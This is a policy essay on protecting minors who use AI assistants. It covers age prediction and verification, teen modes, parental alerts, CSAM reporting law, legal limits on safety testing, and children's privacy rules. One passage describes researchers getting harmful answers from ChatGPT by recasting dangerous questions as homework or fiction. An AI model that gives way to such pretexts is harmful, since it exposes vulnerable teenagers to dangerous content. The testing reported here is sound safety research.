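The simplest method is to ask users their age, as ChatGPT does with new users, but a 13-year-old can enter 19. Testers for *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media, registered accounts with ages from 13 to 19. ChatGPT never asked them to verify those ages with a document or an outside service.

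Age prediction is meant to find minors who lie about their age. OpenAI began using it on ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time and the stated age. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics of conversation. Neither list mentions uploaded pictures, although a photo of a worksheet for 14-year-olds would be a useful clue.

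According to the help page, age prediction "is not perfect". Neither page gives the share of minors the system misses or the share of adults it mistakes for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode.

Even a low error rate for adults can affect many people. Suppose 10 million accounts are registered to adults, but minors use 500,000 of them. A system that recognised 80% of those minors and mistook 5% of the adults for minors would move 400,000 minors and 475,000 adults into teen mode. It would miss the other 100,000 minors. OpenAI says it defaults to the safer experience when it is unsure of someone's age, which should reduce the number of missed minors but put more adults in teen mode.

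### Selfies, identity documents and parents

Adults whom ChatGPT has wrongly placed in teen mode can verify their age through Persona, an outside company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. If the user submits a document, Persona checks the date of birth and whether the selfie matches the photo, which makes it harder for a teenager to use a parent's passport.

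With a selfie alone, software has to estimate the person's age from their face, and the service accepts anyone whose estimate reaches a cut-off. OpenAI's help page gives no cut-off or error rate for Persona's check. The next table shows how the choice of cut-off would matter for invented software whose estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of three years:

| True age | Accepted as an adult, cut-off 18 | Accepted as an adult, cut-off 21 |
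|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 16% | 2% |
| 17 | 37% | 9% |
| 20 | 75% | 37% |
| 30 | over 99% | over 99% |

The higher cut-off stops nearly all the 15-year-olds, but it also rejects most 20-year-olds, who would then need a document.

OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once Persona has verified the user as an adult. A 15-year-old who passes the selfie check could therefore keep the adult version even if their later chats include many school timetables.

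The selfie check also collects another image of someone who may be a child. When age prediction moves an account out of the adult version, OpenAI invites the user to verify their age, even if the prediction was right. Some 15-year-olds will presumably send a selfie hoping to pass for 18. OpenAI says that Persona deletes selfies and documents within seven days and that OpenAI never receives them. Privacy law, covered later, sets further limits.

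A linked parent account relies on someone who knows the child's real age, but the teenager chooses whether to link and can unlink at any time. Common Sense Media noted in an earlier assessment that parental controls help only if parents know about them, take the time to link the accounts and get their teenager's permission.

### What changes for a minor's pictures

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features within ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it turns on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It adds study tools and limits sensitive content, such as gore and violent roleplay.

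The announced change for uploaded pictures is a reminder not to share private or sensitive images. In OpenAI's example, it appears before a teenager shares a photo of handwritten maths notes. If it appears even for images this harmless, teenagers may soon stop reading it. The reminder could make someone think twice about sending a nude selfie, but it might also discourage a child from showing a wound they need help with. OpenAI does not say that it uses different classifier thresholds for teenagers' uploads.

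The Youth AI Safety Institute entered personal and sensitive data into its teen accounts but could not trigger a similar "check before sharing" warning. The institute does not say in its assessment whether the testers tried uploading a photo, so the image reminder may still work.

Koh (2026) reports in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* that Google stops Gemini from claiming to be human or playing harmful characters when a registered user is under 18. But some people use Gemini without an account, so Google has no registered age for them. Anthropic requires an account for Claude, routinely analyses users' activity for signs that they are under 18, and disables the accounts of minors it finds. Koh mentions no special rules for uploaded pictures at either company.

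### How age errors affect an injury photo

A 15-year-old whose account the system wrongly treats as an adult's might send ChatGPT a photo of a fresh cut. The CSAM checks work the same way, since they do not depend on the sender's age. But the teenager gets neither the upload reminder nor the extra limits on sensitive content, and no parent receives an alert. The reply may still suit a teenager if their age becomes clear in the conversation. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT acknowledged that a user was 13 but left the account in the adult version.

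Suppose a 40-year-old sends the same photo and ChatGPT wrongly classifies them as a minor. They may see a reminder before uploading it and get a more guarded answer, particularly if the wound is graphic or self-inflicted. To remove the restrictions, they have to give Persona a selfie or an identity document, which is annoying and reduces their privacy, but they can still ask for first aid. For an injury photo, mistaking a minor for an adult is usually worse, which supports OpenAI's decision to choose the safer version when in doubt.

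The balance is different at Anthropic, where an adult mistaken for a minor could lose access to Claude altogether. A correctly identified 15-year-old also loses access, which protects them from bad replies but denies them good ones, possibly when they need advice about a wound.

### Tests with simulated teenagers

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. For seven days, testers behaved like younger teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts about puberty, homework and locker combinations, including during school hours and in the afternoon. Some testers said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts into teen mode.

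This is worrying, but it doesn't show that age prediction never works. If there were five accounts, a system that recognised 45% of minors would miss all five about one time in 20. The accounts were also used for only a week, and OpenAI's system uses longer-term patterns. Still, a 13-year-old could send many photos in a week, and a clear statement of age should be enough to prompt a check.

The institute also tested parental alerts. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), parents cannot normally see their teenager's chats, but OpenAI may notify them when its system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The testers created more than a dozen accounts, linked each to a parent, and posed as teenagers in crisis for periods ranging from under five minutes to an hour. One tester asked how to cut more deeply. None of the parents received an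 alert.

Two accounts that the institute had used for weeks did trigger alerts. Before the launch, 990 prompts on one account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, 450 prompts on the other produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Tech Times UK's headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), makes the system look worse than the evidence justifies. Psychiatrists had judged that only 251 of the 450 prompts called for crisis resources, some of those concerned conditions that the alerts do not cover, and nobody would expect a separate alert for every message.

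The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a single disclosure is. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and updated a help article to say so. Some test accounts had been linked for less time than that, but others for longer.

Another test helps to assess both explanations. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published it in November 2026 in *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the method. The researchers registered four accounts to 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. They linked each account to a parent account, left the child's account unused for at least a day, and then asked 30 questions about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and drugs.

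The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents had still received none when the researchers stopped checking, at least five days after the test.

The British and Irish results suggest that an alert can arrive without weeks of worrying conversations on the account. But a three-hour delay cannot explain why no alerts arrived in the US and Canada, because those accounts had been linked for at least a day. The cause could be a regional difference, a reviewer's decision or something else. The test shows that the alerts can fail, but four parents are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

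Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) quotes the group's finding that ChatGPT failed to alert parents in "almost all cases". The group may have counted conversations, which far outnumbered alerts, and that would explain why the finding sounds worse than two parents out of four.

The 41% in that headline is the share of first answers that the researchers judged harmful (49 of 120). When the first answer was safe, they spent up to 20 more minutes trying to get a harmful one, often by saying that the question was for homework or fiction. This raised the total to 98, or 82%. The second figure mostly measures how well the safeguards hold up against repeated attempts to get around them. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful answers, because every question was about a dangerous subject.

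The Youth AI Safety Institute was more positive about what ChatGPT told teenagers. It found that the assistant generally did not give them self-harm methods, and its clinical reviewers considered much of the advice sound. However, ChatGPT asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, nearly every reply to a prompt that called for crisis resources contained at least one question, such as whether the teenager felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. In one prompt, a teenager with a deep cut that would not stay closed said they could not tell their mother and asked how to bandage it. The institute acknowledges that a change in the underlying model, rather than teen mode, could have caused the drop in questions.

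None of these results shows what happens when a child sends a photo of an injury. The institute attached files only in its homework tests, where ChatGPT with Study mode off often suggested the tutoring feature but still completed all 80 assignments. Brinsa mentions questions but no pictures when describing the other test. Alerts might be less reliable for photos. A child who sends a picture of a cut and asks only about stitches has typed nothing about self-harm, and OpenAI's general moderation model missed most self-harm pictures in the test described earlier.

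More alerts would not always make children safer. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lives with an abusive father and says he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. A reviewer who reads the conversation before contacting a parent could notice this and look for another way to help her.

### Trust and compulsory age checks

Critics of ChatGPT for Teens mostly object to the lack of evidence, not to a separate version for minors. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, supported age-appropriate versions in principle but wanted proof that the safeguards work. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, reported that experts want OpenAI to show it can be trusted before such products "get a pass".

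The launch gave the Youth AI Safety Institute some reason to doubt OpenAI's promises. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August but did not start them until 10 September, and it has not published safety data for each feature that parents or researchers could use to check those promises. The institute wants teenagers kept off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. Its funders include makers of some products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), though it says it has full editorial independence.

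OpenAI disputed the institute's findings and defended its process for linking accounts. It told reporters that it was reviewing *Safety Not Found*, but argued that the institute does not apply its method consistently across AI products. It has also begun publishing results of under-18 safety tests for its models. These steps are useful but do not explain why two parents whose accounts had been linked for at least a day received no alert. OpenAI could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many minors its age prediction misses and how long alerts take to arrive.

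Koh argues that age checks should be compulsory because voluntary accounts and unchecked birthdays cannot protect every child. If only some companies check ages, minors can move to the chatbot with the fewest restrictions.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, opposes checking every user's age. Its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that such checks inconvenience adults and force companies to collect more personal information. It proposes a "child flag" that parents can turn on once in a device's settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for the child.

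The flag is especially useful for moderating images because it identifies a minor without requiring a selfie. It would also work when a child enters a false birthday, if a parent had set up the device. But it would miss children whose parents never turn it on, or who borrow an adult's phone. For an assistant, the flag should turn on a teen version rather than block the service, so that a child can still ask about a cut.

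Zhang Renwen, a communication researcher quoted by Koh, proposes making youth safety filters the default for everyone. That would be too restrictive for some adult uses, but it makes sense for injury photos, because an adult who has self-harmed may need to be asked about it as much as a 15-year-old.

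## What the law requires when abuse is suspected

In the US, a company's duty to report a suspected abuse image depends on what the company knows about the picture, not on the sender's age. A 15-year-old who uploads a nude picture of themselves can therefore trigger the same report as an adult who collects such pictures.

### The US duty to report

Section 2258A of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, requires an online service with "actual knowledge" of an apparent crime involving CSAM to report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of minors into illegal sexual activity. If a 14-year-old sends a screenshot in which an adult presses them to meet for sex, the company may have to report it even though the screenshot contains no nude picture.

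The section does not define actual knowledge. A reviewer who has looked at an obvious abuse image clearly has such knowledge, while a classifier score of 0.6 is only grounds for suspicion. A hash match falls in between, because it is strong evidence but the company's staff may not have seen the upload.

Federal law defines the illegal material by "sexually explicit conduct", which includes a lascivious display of the genitals, so nudity alone does not make an image illegal. A photo that a child takes of a rash on their groin to ask for medical advice would normally fall outside that definition, but a reviewer may have only the picture and a short message to judge by.

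Section 2258A does not require companies to monitor users or scan for abuse, partly because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government. If the government forced companies to scan, courts might treat them as its agents and exclude the evidence they found. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that police did not need a warrant to open a file that a company had reported after a hash match but never looked at. The Ninth Circuit held in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) that police did need one. Human review before a report can therefore help keep evidence admissible, and it can also prevent an innocent user from being reported.

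The duty is also limited to sexual exploitation, so a photo of bruises from a parent's beating or of a self-harm cut does not trigger it. State laws require teachers, doctors and some other adults to report suspected child abuse, but legislators did not write those laws with chatbots in mind.

### Fines, legal protection and stored pictures

The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised the maximum fines for companies that knowingly and wilfully fail to report:

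| | Before May 2024 | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First failure | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

Even the highest fine is small for a company the size of OpenAI or Google, so legal protection for companies that report probably influences them at least as much. Section 2258B of the U.S. Code, *Limited liability for providers or domain name registrars*, normally protects a company from lawsuits and prosecution over how it carries out its reporting and preservation duties. The exceptions, which the legislation tracker Lexaris reproduces, include intentional misconduct, malice and reckless disregard of a substantial risk of physical injury.

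Together, these rules encourage a company to report when in doubt. It risks a fine if it wilfully withholds a required report, but it will rarely face consequences for reporting someone by honest mistake. Most of the harm from a mistaken report falls on the person reported. However, Section 2258B does not obviously protect a company that bans someone, because banning is not a reporting or preservation duty.

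The company must preserve the contents of a report for one year after making it, a period that was 90 days before the 2024 act. It must also keep other reasonably accessible files that may provide context, store everything securely and limit which employees can see it. It may keep the material for longer to help fight child exploitation. The company therefore keeps its copy of a reported picture even if the teenager deletes the chat.

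Under U.S. Code section 2258A, the company has "sole discretion" over whether the report includes the sender's email and IP address, the picture and the complete conversation. A report about a blackmailed child could include the child's plea for help, or just the picture and the child's account details. After reviewing the report, NCMEC must make it available to law enforcement. A December 2025 amendment clarified that this includes any supplemental data in the report.

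### Is an AI assistant covered?

Section 2258A applies to a "provider", a word that Congress substituted for a longer phrase in 2018. The term covers electronic communication services and remote computing services, according to the Lobby News' *REPORT Act*, a summary of the bill. An earlier version of the duty, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, used the same two categories and took their definitions from older communications law.

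Under those definitions, an electronic communication service lets users send or receive electronic communications. A remote computing service offers the public computer storage or processing over a network. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store and process what people upload, so they fit the definition of a remote computing service well.

A company could argue that Congress in the 1980s had in mind businesses that stored or processed customers' data, not a model that writes its own replies. That argument looks weak for an uploaded picture, because the service receives and stores it much as a cloud drive would. It would be stronger for a model that runs entirely on a child's phone, but then the company would never receive the picture and would know of nothing to report.

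OpenAI acts as if the duty applies. It also tells developers who build on its models to register with NCMEC or their local hotline. A homework app that stores pupils' photos is probably a provider itself, so its developer should not assume that OpenAI's report is enough. When OpenAI detects CSAM from an app's user, it notifies the developer and gives them a chance to ban that user. If the developer does not deal with a persistent pattern, OpenAI bans the developer.

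### The EU and the UK

In the EU, the dispute is over whether companies may scan messages for CSAM at all. The ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages, so email and messaging services needed an exemption to scan them. A temporary regulation gave them one in 2021, and lawmakers extended it in 2024 until 3 April 2026. Scanning private messages after that date requires a further extension or another legal basis.

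In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent regulation that would let authorities order a service to scan. The European Parliament wanted to limit such orders to users or groups under reasonable suspicion and to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that would not make scanning compulsory but would make the permission for voluntary scanning permanent. The proposal creates no duties until Parliament and the governments adopt the same text.

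This dispute may matter less for an assistant than for a messaging app. The temporary regulation covers services that let people communicate with each other, and a child who sends a photo to ChatGPT is communicating with software. If that puts the upload outside the regulation, the company does not need the exemption to scan it, but still has to comply with data-protection law. A group chat that includes both friends and an assistant would be harder to classify.

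The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to promptly tell the police or judicial authorities. This duty could be broader than the American one, since it is not limited to sexual offences and might cover a photo of a beaten child. It applies to an assistant only if the assistant counts as a hosting service, which is plausible when it stores users' pictures.

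The UK's Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act also provides for companies to report CSAM to the National Crime Agency, but a foreign company that already reports the material to a body such as NCMEC does not have to report it again.

Ofcom explained in 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if users can share content with each other or if it searches several websites. The Act can therefore cover an assistant's web search results but may not cover a picture that a child uploads in a private chat, because no other user can come across it. In February 2026 the British government promised to close this gap by extending the illegal-content duties to all AI chatbots. How well this protects children depends on whether the final wording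 covers uploads or only what the chatbot generates.

| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must an assistant scan private uploads? | No | No general duty | Not clearly, under the 2023 Act |
| Who receives reports? | NCMEC | Police or judicial authorities | National Crime Agency, unless the company reports abroad |
| Does the reporting duty cover assistants? | Very probably | If they count as hosting services | Only partly, under the 2023 Act |

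### Why testing can be a crime

An engineer cannot legally upload an abuse image to test whether an assistant would describe it. US law prohibits possessing or creating CSAM, with no general exception for safety research. OpenAI says the ban prevents it from testing its models with even simulated CSAM. Testing an image generator raises the same problem, because a successful attack would create illegal material.

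The U.S. Code lets companies preserve reported images for longer than a year to help fight exploitation, but it limits employees' access to what the preservation rules require. A team that used those images to test or tune a classifier would take a serious legal risk.

The Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) argues that companies need this kind of testing to find weaknesses before abusers do. The coalition, an industry association that works against online child abuse, also warns that a rise in harmful outputs may only mean that a company has tested more widely. A law that permits testing should therefore not punish a company merely for finding more failures.

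In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to create an exemption under which ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether a model can produce CSAM. The exemption would help with testing image generators, but testing whether a classifier recognises real abuse images might need separate permission. British law already has narrow defences for people who handle such images for a legitimate reason or to prevent crime, though few companies would want to rely on them without official approval.

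New York's proposed Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which OpenAI supported in 2025, would protect companies' responsible work to detect, classify and report AI-generated abuse material. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks other states to update their laws to cover AI-generated and altered images while encouraging safety work by responsible companies. But a state can change only its own criminal law, so a tester in New York could still face federal charges. A dependable US exemption has to come from Congress.

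The main objection to any exemption is that more people would handle images of real children, who never agreed to it. An offender could also pose as a researcher. Both risks are good reasons to approve only a few organisations and keep the images on closed servers, but not to ban testing altogether, since an untested classifier also leaves children at risk.

### A 15-year-old who asks for help

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uploads a sexually explicit picture of herself and writes, "I sent this to a boy I met online and now he wants $200. What do I do?" The picture is self-generated, meaning that the minor shown in it took it, freely or under pressure. The Tech Coalition's *Developer Good Practices* prefers the term "perceived first-person". "Perceived" is useful because a picture that looks like an ordinary selfie may not show who demanded it.

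The picture is probably new, so a classifier has to detect it. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that ChatGPT blocks CSAM and related requests outright. If it blocks this upload without considering the girl's question, she may see a refusal when she expected advice.

If a reviewer then confirms that the picture is CSAM, the company has to report it. Section 2258A has no exception for pictures sent by the person they show. A report can help the girl because the police may be able to trace the blackmailer, especially if the report includes her message and his username. Without those details, the report would mainly identify her as the person who uploaded an illegal image.

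Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, the company also bans her account immediately. Section 2258A does not require the ban, so OpenAI could legally report the picture, remove it and leave her account open. The best argument for an automatic ban is that an offender could pretend to be the child in the picture. A company could address that risk by restricting uploads while a trained reviewer reads the conversation, which would stop further images without ending the girl's access to advice.

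She also needs a referral to support, such as Take It Down. An assistant could tell her not to pay or send more pictures, to save the threats and the boy's username, and to tell an adult she trusts. The company can give her this help while it makes the report.

A minor shown in CSAM has more legal protection if she reports it directly to NCMEC. The 2024 REPORT Act protects anyone shown in CSAM as a minor from lawsuits and prosecution for reporting it to NCMEC's CyberTipline, even if they include a copy. Parents and some other representatives get the same protection. The act does not cover uploading the image to an AI assistant.

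The protection also has exceptions that look harsh for a frightened teenager. The U.S. Congress excluded negligent conduct and any activity that violates the federal law on producing CSAM. A company such as OpenAI loses its protection for reporting only if its conduct is at least reckless, so on paper a child has to meet a stricter standard. It is unclear whether the production exception could apply to a selfie, because that law is aimed at people who use or persuade a minor to take part in sexual conduct.

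Prosecutors would have little reason to charge a blackmailed girl for asking for help, but fear of being charged could still keep her silent. Some jurisdictions are more lenient toward minors who make or share nude pictures of themselves, but their rules were not designed for a child who shows the picture to an AI assistant. Some US states have lighter rules for teenagers who share nudes. In the UK, a minor who takes such a picture commits an offence, but since 2016 police have been able to record the case without pursuing it when prosecution would not be in the public interest. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse left countries free to exempt private, consensual pictures of minors over the age of consent.

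The safest solution is to prevent the upload. If a child mentions a nude picture, the assistant can reply straight away that it can help without seeing the picture. This avoids a report based on the image, spares the child a stranger's review of it, and still lets the child explain the threat.

### Warnings written for offenders

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the ChatGPT warnings of November 2026 as interventions that "interrupt harmful behavior". According to AiSeek, the warning explains that sexualising children causes harm even when AI generates the content, and points users to services that can help them stop offending.

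That message is sensible for an adult who has typed a request for abuse images. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI developed the approach with two charities, Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, and two academics. The foundation has long experience with people who worry about their own sexual thoughts or behaviour towards children. An independent evaluation examined a trial of deterrent messages, but a message that discourages offenders may affect a victim very differently.

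A victim could trigger the warning by mistake. The 15-year-old might ask, "Can you find the site where he posted my nudes?" A classifier that gives too little weight to "my" could treat this as a search for CSAM. She would then see a message about how to stop offending, lose the conversation and be unable to use ChatGPT normally for 24 hours, possibly while the blackmailer's deadline passed. The specialist support available during the pause helps her only if it includes services for victims.

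The removed conversation might also contain her notes about the threats. If the company has reported the case, it may have to keep a copy for a year, but that doesn't give her access to it. OpenAI could let users save the text, without any illegal images, before it removes the conversation.

OpenAI's published rules can also treat a victim more severely than a potential offender. An adult whose first attempt to find abusive material triggers the warning may lose access for a day, while the rules require an immediate ban for a girl who uploads her own picture. Reporting the upload has a legal basis, because it contains an actual image and a failed search may not, but that doesn't justify locking her out for longer.

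The pause still has advantages over a permanent ban. It gives a person who is starting to look for abuse images a reason to stop and seek help, and a user flagged by mistake loses a day's access instead of the account. But for a suspected victim, even a day is too long. A better design would open a separate support page and let the user choose between "I need help with something that happened to me" and "I'm worried about my own behaviour". An offender could pick the first option, but would gain little from a list of helplines for victims.

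### Guidance on disclosures

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly commissioned guidance from the Tech Coalition on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual exploitation or abuse. The coalition had published it by mid-November 2026. Disclosures need their own rules because they may not include an image, and deciding whether to report an image doesn't determine what to say to the person who sent it.

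Such conversations are probably common. Our Wave's *Are AI Tools Safe for Survivors of Sexual Harm?* cites a US survey of 645 people, including 259 survivors of sexual assault, in which at least one in four used chatbots to help process their experiences. The figure is not specific to minors, but Thorn's survey found that some children turn to AI after sexual contact online. Our Wave argues that almost nobody checks whether the tools are safe for survivors.

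*AI Generated CSAM*, from the Marie Collins Foundation, a British charity that supports victims, tells adults who don't understand the technology to "focus on the child" and follow their usual safeguarding procedures. An assistant can focus on the child by believing them, avoiding blame and asking whether they are safe now. However, it cannot follow safeguarding procedures as a teacher would, because it has no school safeguarding lead to call and may not know where the child lives.

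Like a teacher who hears a disclosure, an assistant should not promise to keep it secret, because the company may have to report what the child sends. But a blunt warning about reports and police could end the conversation. An assistant could say early on, "I can't promise this stays private, but you're not in trouble with me, and I can help you find someone to talk to." This wording needs testing with survivors and youth workers, and such testing is legal because it requires no abuse images.

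## What privacy law requires for pictures of children

Privacy law covers harmless pictures as well as illegal ones, so a company may need a parent's permission to receive a picture that no moderation tool should flag. For example, a 12-year-old girl in Ohio might photograph a maths worksheet to ask an AI assistant about one of the questions. The picture shows her full name, her school's crest and her little brother's face, and her phone has saved the coordinates of their house in the file.

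### When a photo is personal information

The main US privacy law for children under 13 is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the detailed rule. Under eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions*, personal information includes a first and last name, a photo that contains a child's image, and location data that identifies a street and town. The girl's name, her brother's face and the coordinates all qualify.

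The school crest is not on the list, but it becomes personal information if the company combines it with an identifier, such as her name or account number. If she had written only her first name, sat alone and turned off location data, the picture itself might contain nothing on the list, but the app would still receive her IP address. A service can collect that without asking a parent only if it collects no other personal information and uses the address just to run the service.

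COPPA applies even when children volunteer information, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, so it covers the photo the girl chose to send. It does not cover information from adults, so it would not apply if her father sent the same photo. It also does not protect the 14-year-old who sent a picture of a cut, because it covers only children under 13.

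Where COPPA applies, the company must tell a parent what it collects and why, and get the parent's verifiable consent before collecting it. Parents can later see the information and have it deleted. These rules are reasonable when a child uploads a worksheet but could be dangerous when a child wants to show an assistant a bruise that a parent caused. COPPA's exception for protecting a child's safety covers names and contact details but not photos.

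The FTC's guide allows a children's website to post photos without parental consent if it first blurs the faces and removes other personal information, such as location data. That advice covers publishing, but even an assistant that keeps a picture private has probably collected the child's information once the original reaches its servers. The guide also says that an app collects nothing if it edits a photo on the phone and never transmits it. For example, a girl might photograph question 4 of her maths homework in a picture that also includes her name, her brother's face and location coordinates. A homework app could therefore crop the picture to the question and remove the coordinates on the phone before uploading it, because the assistant doesn't need those details to explain the maths.

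A service may accept a recording of a child's voice without parental consent if it uses the recording only to answer the request and then deletes it immediately. The FTC has made no equivalent exception for photos, so a service can more easily accept a question that a child reads aloud than a photo of the same question.

### A service that bans children under 13

Under COPPA, a homework app aimed at primary school pupils has to assume that every user is a child. A general-audience assistant has duties only if it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. It does not have to investigate ages, and if it asks for a date of birth in a neutral way, it may rely on the answer, even when a 12-year-old claims to be 20.

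Banning children under 13 in the terms of use does not by itself exempt a service from children's privacy law. The FTC can still decide that the service is directed to children, based on its content, its marketing and its actual users. A general-audience service can also gain actual knowledge later that a user is under 13, for example when a worried parent writes in. The FTC's guide gives another example, in which a child posts that she attends an elementary school, which could tell the operator her age.

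It is unsettled whether a company knows that a user is a child when its model can read "Grade 6" at the top of an uploaded worksheet but no employee has seen it. FTC staff wrote in guidance for advertising networks that actual knowledge is likely when someone tells the company directly or when one of its representatives recognises the facts. A company could argue that a model is not a representative and, more convincingly, that parents and teachers also photograph sixth-grade worksheets.

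The company's position is weaker if the girl types "I'm 11 and this is my homework", because she has told the service her age directly. If the model then simplifies its answer to suit her, the company would struggle to argue that it never received the statement. OpenAI's age prediction is less useful as evidence of actual knowledge, because a 12-year-old and a 16-year-old can get the same result.

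Once a company knows a user is a child, it must get a parent's consent or promptly delete what it collected. Closing the account is not enough if an uploaded worksheet remains in a separate file library.

The FTC's guide gives a maximum penalty of $53,088 per violation. The largest recent case was against TikTok, and Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* describes the settlement as one of the largest ever under COPPA. The US Justice Department had accused TikTok of letting children aged 12 and under bypass its restricted "Kids Mode", according to MediaPost's *TikTok, DOJ Settle Children's Privacy Charges For $400M* (2026). At the maximum rate, $400 million would correspond to only about 7,500 violations, so the penalty for a service with many child users depends far more on negotiation than on multiplying the maximum by the number of violations.

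The case over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is a closer precedent for AI assistants. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the US government accused it of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely and failing to honour parents' deletion requests. Amazon had argued that it kept the recordings partly to improve its speech recognition. An AI company could be tempted to keep children's photos for the same reason.

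### What the 2025 amendments changed

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) added biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and facial templates, to the existing definition of personal information. A facial template is a set of numbers that software calculates from a face and can use to recognise the person again. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the amendments.

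A photo of the brother's face was already personal information, so the change matters if a company deletes the photo but keeps a template of his face. The FTC first proposed covering all data derived from a face, then narrowed the wording to identifiers that "can be used" to recognise someone. A perceptual hash of the worksheet would probably fall outside the definition, since it is used to find copies of a picture and not to recognise the people in it. It is less clear whether the definition covers an embedding, the list of numbers that some classifiers use, because an embedding may or may not contain enough detail about a face to identify the same child elsewhere.

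Companies asked the FTC to exempt photos that they use only to estimate a visitor's age, and it declined. As a result, a service might need a parent's consent before it could check whether a visitor was young enough to require that consent. The rule has not changed, but in February 2026 the FTC said in a policy statement that it would not take action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect information solely to check age, provided they meet conditions such as deleting it promptly.

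The amendments also forbid companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. A company needs a written policy that states why it collects the information, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it. The FTC rejected requests to allow permanent storage for purposes such as security, though a company can keep information for those purposes for a reasonable fixed period. ChatGPT keeps a chat until the user deletes it, which would be hard to reconcile with this rule if the company knew the user was 12.

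For AI training, the FTC distinguished between sharing information and using it. A homework app may send a picture of a worksheet to another company's model if that is necessary to answer the question, but it needs separate parental consent if the other company also wants to train its models on the picture. An app that trains its own model must disclose that purpose and get consent for it, but the separate-consent requirement covers only disclosures to third parties. The amendments therefore place more restrictions on a small developer that shares pictures than on a large company that collects them and trains on them itself.

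### Worksheets that belong to a school

Different rules apply if a child's school provides the assistant. The US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act protects education records held by schools and the contractors that act for them. FTC guidance has long let a school consent on parents' behalf when a service collects pupils' information only for an educational purpose. The FTC considered adding this to the COPPA rule but left it out in 2025 because the Department of Education was planning its own changes.

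Some states go further. California, for example, bars school technology providers from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. These school rules don't help much when the girl opens her own account at home, even if the worksheet is the same.

### The same picture in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people of every age. The UK's version is still very similar. Both cover any information that relates to an identifiable person, so that includes the crest as well as the name, the face and the coordinates.

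A company must have a legal basis for each use of the picture, and consent is one of several. To answer a child's question about the picture, a company may rely on its contract with the user, although it is doubtful that a 12-year-old can legally make one. For security checks and often for training, companies generally rely on "legitimate interests", which they must weigh against the user's rights. Under the GDPR, a child's interests need particular care in that balance.

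The age of digital consent matters only when the company relies on consent. EU countries can set it anywhere from 13 to 16, and the UK has chosen 13. Below that age, a parent has to agree, so a 14-year-old could consent alone in the UK but not in Germany, where the limit is 16. Under the GDPR's introductory text, parental consent should not be necessary for counselling or preventive services offered directly to a child. A helpline's chatbot fits that description well, but a general assistant that receives a photo of a self-harm cut may not.

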